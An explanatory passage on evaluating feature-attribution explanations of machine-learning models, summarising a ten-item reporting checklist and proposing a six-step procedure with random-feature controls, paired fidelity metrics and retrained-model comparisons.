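In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. The first five items cover the model and its output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path or sampling method. The other five cover the method's mathematical guarantees, approximation error and random seeds, a randomisation test, metrics, and known failure modes. The metrics item asks for at least one fidelity metric and one stability metric. Elsewhere, they advise using several different metrics and reporting any disagreements.

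The checklist doesn't require retrained models or a comparison with random features. Its stability metrics cover small input changes or variation in the explanation of one model. One of its own examples, an infidelity of 0.012 for a model that predicts the probability of default, shows why a comparison is needed. Infidelity is a squared error, so the typical gap is about 11 percentage points, and a reader can't tell whether random scores would have done any worse.

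The following procedure fills these gaps:

1. State the purpose of the explanation, the model output, the feature groups and the baseline. Give a reason for the baseline, and repeat the analysis with another reasonable one.
2. Run the attribution method several times on the same model and input. Increase the number of samples until the top features settle, and report the remaining noise.
3. Remove the top features and record the change in output. Do the same with equally many random features, averaged over at least ten draws, and report the difference.
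4. Test fidelity with two metrics that have different weaknesses, and include random scores as a control.
5. Train several more models with different seeds and training samples, and keep those with similar accuracy. Explain the same inputs with the same method and baseline, and test each explanation on its own model before comparing them.
6. Report every score separately, along with its variation across inputs. If a composite is useful, print its components next to it.

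In the fourth step, using two of the five metrics that Saifullah and colleagues found to be strongly correlated would add little to using one. Faithfulness correlation and the test in which Selbæk and Hammer rebuild a model's predictions make a better pair, because each detects an error that the other misses. The rebuilding test detects doubled scores, and faithfulness correlation detects when an explanation has credited income's effect to an identical savings feature. An analyst who uses the rebuilding test should also report how well the best sum of separate feature effects can fit the model, as Selbæk and Hammer do.

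A developer debugging one model or a lender checking a single notice can skip the fifth step. A researcher making a scientific claim should put the most effort into that step and include different model families as well as different seeds.
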